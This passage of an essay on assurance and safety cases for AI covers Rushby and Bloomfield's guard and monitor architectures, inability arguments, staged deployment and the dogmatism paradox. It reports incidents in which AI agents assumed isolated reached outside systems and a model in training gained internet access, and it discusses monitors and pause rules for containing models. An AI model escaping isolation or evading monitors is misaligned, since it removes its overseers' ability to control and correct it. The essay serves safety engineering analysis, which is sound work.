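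Both conditions are hard for a self-driving car to meet. Other road users do unexpected things. The car's vision system learned from examples, so engineers cannot tell from its program how it will interpret an unfamiliar scene.

Rushby considers relaxing the criterion for such systems but decides against it. He would still require that nothing has been overlooked, but would accept weaker evidence for the individual claims. For example, if an aircraft lost its airspeed readings, its computers could estimate the speed from satellite positioning and earlier data, and engineers would acknowledge in the case that the estimate is rough. This works when engineers know what they are unsure about. With a learning system, they often can't list the ways it might go wrong, and accepting weaker evidence about the ones they have listed doesn't help them find the rest. Rushby's remedy relaxes the demand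 for strong evidence but not the demand for complete evidence, which is likely to be the harder of the two to meet with a learning system.

He concedes that assurance cases for autonomous systems in unpredictable surroundings "cannot be watertight", but he sees no credible basis for belief other than a "comprehensive attempt to think of everything that can go wrong". A team can make that attempt for any system, but for a learning system even a thorough attempt may not justify confidence in the result.

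### Trusting the guard instead of the model

Classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider infeasible for AI. They conclude that engineers should trust the AI part as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered and highly assured, that guard against its mistakes. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they criticize the shift of attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

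Suppose the makers of the protection system add a neural network that predicts overheating and shuts the plant down early, but keep the old mechanism, which acts at a fixed temperature. If the network can trigger a shutdown but never prevent one, its mistakes will reduce production without making the plant less safe, provided that unnecessary shutdowns are harmless. The makers then need a claim that the network cannot block or delay the old mechanism, which they can check from the wiring, but no claim about what the network has learned.

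Rushby describes a general version called the simplex architecture. A sophisticated component runs the system, a monitor checks that it stays within safe limits, and a crude but verified component takes over when it gets close to them. A simple monitor may have no faults at all, which makes it unusually valuable. Suppose the main component fails on one demand in 1,000, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the monitor has a fault. If those two estimates are independent, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most:

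> 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary components like this, because the same difficult demand may defeat both. A monitor without faults works on the difficult demands too. (Rushby's text multiplies by the confidence that the monitor has no faults, but the calculation needs the chance that it has one.)

The method depends on finding something simple to monitor. Nobody has an independent way to check whether a car's vision system has interpreted the scene correctly. A monitor can use a map to predict that a petrol station should appear on the left and check that the vision system reports it, but a system that passes this check could still miss a child in the road. Another kind of monitor compares the current situation with those in earlier, incident-free driving and raises an alarm if the situation is new. This helps with the completeness problem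 because nobody has to think of the situation in advance, but the monitor raises no alarm when a dangerous situation looks familiar.

Where no guard can check the property that matters, the remaining option is to claim less. For self-driving cars, Rushby suggests the goal of being at least as good as a human driver, perhaps more than 165,000 miles between crashes. That is much less demanding than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A weaker claim has fewer potential defeaters, since a single missed stop sign no longer refutes it. But the public may not want cars that meet only the weaker claim.

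### Arguing that a model cannot do harm

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to the AI model itself. Its example is an "inability" argument, that is, an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The two subclaims are that the model would not make conventional attackers more effective, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

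An argument that a model lacks an ability needs the insight into AI that Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers haven't found the instructions that bring it out. A user with better instructions or additional software may later succeed with the same model.

For a fragment of the case with seven components, the researchers calculated that 95 per cent confidence in the overall claim required 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, whether they multiplied the confidences or added up the doubts. If a whole case had 70 such components, each would need about 99.93 per cent. They doubt that people could justify such figures, especially for judgements about the future, and suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might ease the problem. They also tried having language models act as an expert panel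 to estimate the probabilities. Other people can repeat this procedure, but that doesn't show that its estimates are accurate.

Since an incomplete case still needs every potential defeater dismissed or accepted, the researchers propose an order for the work. They rank a defeater by four things:

- how far it would lower confidence in the top claim;
- how badly it would damage the logic of the argument;
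- how likely it is to prove true;
- how much effort it would take to resolve.

The ranking helps a team use its time well if the team works through the whole list. If a deadline cuts the work short, the remaining doubts will tend to be those that take a lot of time or money to investigate, and for an AI model these may include important ones. The ranking also omits doubts that nobody has raised. To find those, the researchers recommend outside challengers whose explicit job is to look for flaws. This improves the search but doesn't give the team a way to decide when to end it.

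They expect a confidence figure to help engineers decide when to stop work on less critical systems. For the most critical ones, they write, it may be clear even without a figure that "maximum assurance effort will always be necessary". A team cannot use that as a stopping criterion, because it could always do more.

### When do AI developers call a case finished?

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the aviation guidelines DO-178C, so developers decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. In July 2026, during an internal test, AI agents that OpenAI had assumed were isolated gained access to outside systems, including Hugging Face's (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a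 model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

An assurance case for such a test would have included the side-claim that the agents could not escape. Relying on a guard makes the guard's own defeaters more important.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. This concern is close to Rushby's worry about predictability.

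The procedure is more specific than the ideal. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, reports that someone from another team must write a dissent, looking for flaws in the case and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. In practice, a case is finished when the team has answered the dissent and nobody has vetoed the run.

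That combines the recorded-doubts reading with a set of signatures. The dissent resembles a small countercase, and the single veto gives a lone worried reviewer power that the Challenger engineers did not have. But reviewers still need to know when not to use the veto. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists "residual risk completeness" among the guidelines and says he still worries about "the enumeration pattern". He presumably means that people who go through a list of risks will miss any that are not on it.

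As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before its public release. At each stage, reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access, so they must judge what "sufficient" means.

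Outside assessors can also tell readers part of what an assessment left out. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that six people from the testing organisation Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months to complement its safety cases. Their search will end when the four months are up, but they plan to publish the questions they could not assess, which readers could not learn from a simple approval.

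InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a wider rule, under which companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a set capability threshold. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this and what governments would do.

Definitions from outside the company use similar words. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, ties assurance to "sufficient confidence" among the relevant stakeholders. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". "Sufficient" and "acceptably" leave as much to judgement as "credible" does in the indefeasibility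 criterion. The criterion is more useful in one respect, even for AI, because it directs people to look for doubts that could change the decision and these definitions don't.

### A stated system, use and date

Both definitions limit what a case covers. Feakins and colleagues refer to a given context, and the framework's top claim applies only while a system operates "within its defined scope". Evaluators who sign off the protection system similarly judge one version of it, for one use, on the evidence available at the time. If they call the case indefeasible, this cannot mean it will stay so when the version, use or evidence changes.

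Several events should lead people to reopen a case:

- The system changes, for example because the makers update its software or a developer retrains a model.
- People use it differently. An operator may run the plant at higher power, so that temperatures rise faster, or a company may give a chatbot access to its email.
- The surroundings change. Someone may publish a new method of attack, or a neighbouring system may start sending it different data.
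- An incident, test or audit shows that an assumption was false.
- An accident elsewhere reveals a kind of failure that nobody on the team had considered.

It is also sensible to give the approval an expiry date, in case none of these changes comes to anyone's attention.

Bloomfield and Rushby want assurance to be "continuous" and "incremental". Deductive steps help because reviewers can check each one separately. If the makers replace a temperature sensor, reviewers can start with the claims that mention it and leave the analysis of the control logic alone. But the side-claim that the listed hazards are the only ones concerns the whole system, and almost any change could make it false. Reviewers therefore need to repeat at least part of the hazard search, because they may miss a hazard the change created if they recheck only the obviously affected claims.

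People must also decide whether to keep the system running in the meantime. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all related training runs when a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, could invalidate the case. On 20 September 2026 a model in training gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Aviation regulators sometimes let aircraft with a known fault keep flying. Rushby cites a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying and the repairs are imperfect. Continuing to operate is reasonable when the fault cannot cause a catastrophe by itself, but aviation is a poor guide when the doubt is about the barrier meant to contain everything else.

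### Letting the first claim cover less

The aviation practice of approving a small fleet for a short period, described earlier, has a mathematical basis. Let a be the probability that an aircraft type has no serious fault, and let f be the probability that a faulty one fails on any given flight. Then:

> P(no failure in n flights) = a + (1 − a)(1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a is 0.9 and f is one in 10,000. The chance of a failure is just under 1 per cent in the first 1,000 flights, but about 10 per cent over 100,000 flights. The same evidence therefore supports a claim about the first 1,000 flights much better than one about 100,000. If the first 10,000 flights pass without a failure, the probability that the type has no serious fault rises from 0.90 to 0.96, and the regulator has better grounds for the next decision.

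Nobody knows f in practice, but Strigini and Povyakalo worked out the worst case. Rushby reports their finding that, when a is above 0.9, the forecast stays well above a as long as the flights already completed without failure exceed a tenth of the total in the forecast. About 1,000 failure-free test flights would thus support a forecast covering nearly 10,000 flights, and completing those without failure would support a forecast covering nearly 100,000. Five or six such stages would reach the 100 million to one billion flights that an aircraft type may make in its lifetime.

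This depends on the later flights resembling the earlier ones. AI developers often break that condition when they expand deployment. OpenAI trains its models in isolation, and employees then give them access to the company's messages, code and parts of the internet. A million harmless actions in isolation are weak evidence of what a model will do with those permissions. Retraining also weakens the earlier record, because it comes from a different version. A popular AI service can receive more requests in a day than an aircraft type makes flights in years, so it makes more sense to limit the number of users and the model's permissions than the months of operation.

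A small first stage can still expose doubts that nobody had raised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Learning this way is safe only if people can recover from the first failure. Aviation has a rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe, and an AI developer who relies on staged deployment needs to argue that something similar holds for its system.

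### Incident reports after sign-off

Staged deployment also depends on people taking bad news seriously once they have approved a system. A philosophical puzzle, the dogmatism paradox, seems to give them a reason not to. Saul Kripke raised it in a lecture, and Gilbert Harman published it in his 1973 book *Thought*. Applied to the protection system, it runs as follows:

1. The team knows that the system is safe.
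2. If the system is safe, any evidence that it is unsafe is misleading.
3. So the team knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. People may disregard evidence that they know to be misleading.
5. So the team may disregard every future report that the system is unsafe.

The conclusion is absurd, although each step looks harmless. Harman answers that people can lose knowledge by learning something new. At sign-off the team may know that the system is safe and that a report to the contrary would be misleading. When a credible report arrives, the team's justification may no longer be good enough for it to know either of these things, so the team loses the premise it needed to dismiss the report. This can happen even if the system is safe and the report is misleading, as Mrs Grabit's story was.

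If a report arrives that would change the decision, the team should treat it as a reason to question the case's claim that no credible information would do so. The indefeasibility criterion makes it tempting to use that claim to dismiss the report as not credible. The team may use its earlier evidence to judge the report, but not the fact that it signed the case.

Earlier evidence can be strong enough to outweigh a single report. Suppose the probability that the system is unsafe is 0.002, and each incident report is five times as likely from an unsafe system as from a safe one. If the reports are independent, the probability rises like this:

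| Reports received | Probability that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.20 |

In the earlier example, deployment made sense if the probability was below 0.01. One report raises the probability to 0.0099, so the team may reasonably keep the system running. After a second report, it should stop the system. But a team that dismisses the first report as misleading and resets its estimate to 0.002 will dismiss the second and third for the same reason. It can make a defensible decision each time without noticing that the reports together justify stopping the system.

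Harman's answer covers only evidence that has already arrived. Kripke raised a harder version of the problem, in which people who now know something decide to avoid future evidence against it so that they can't be misled. A company could do this by making incidents difficult to report. That would destroy much of its case, because 10,000 flights without a recorded failure are weak evidence if nobody would have recorded one.

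A rule about the burden of proof is a better protection than trusting the team to stay open-minded. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI adopted such a rule for alerts during training and testing. When an alert suggests that a model has violated a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whatever they believed about the model when the run began.
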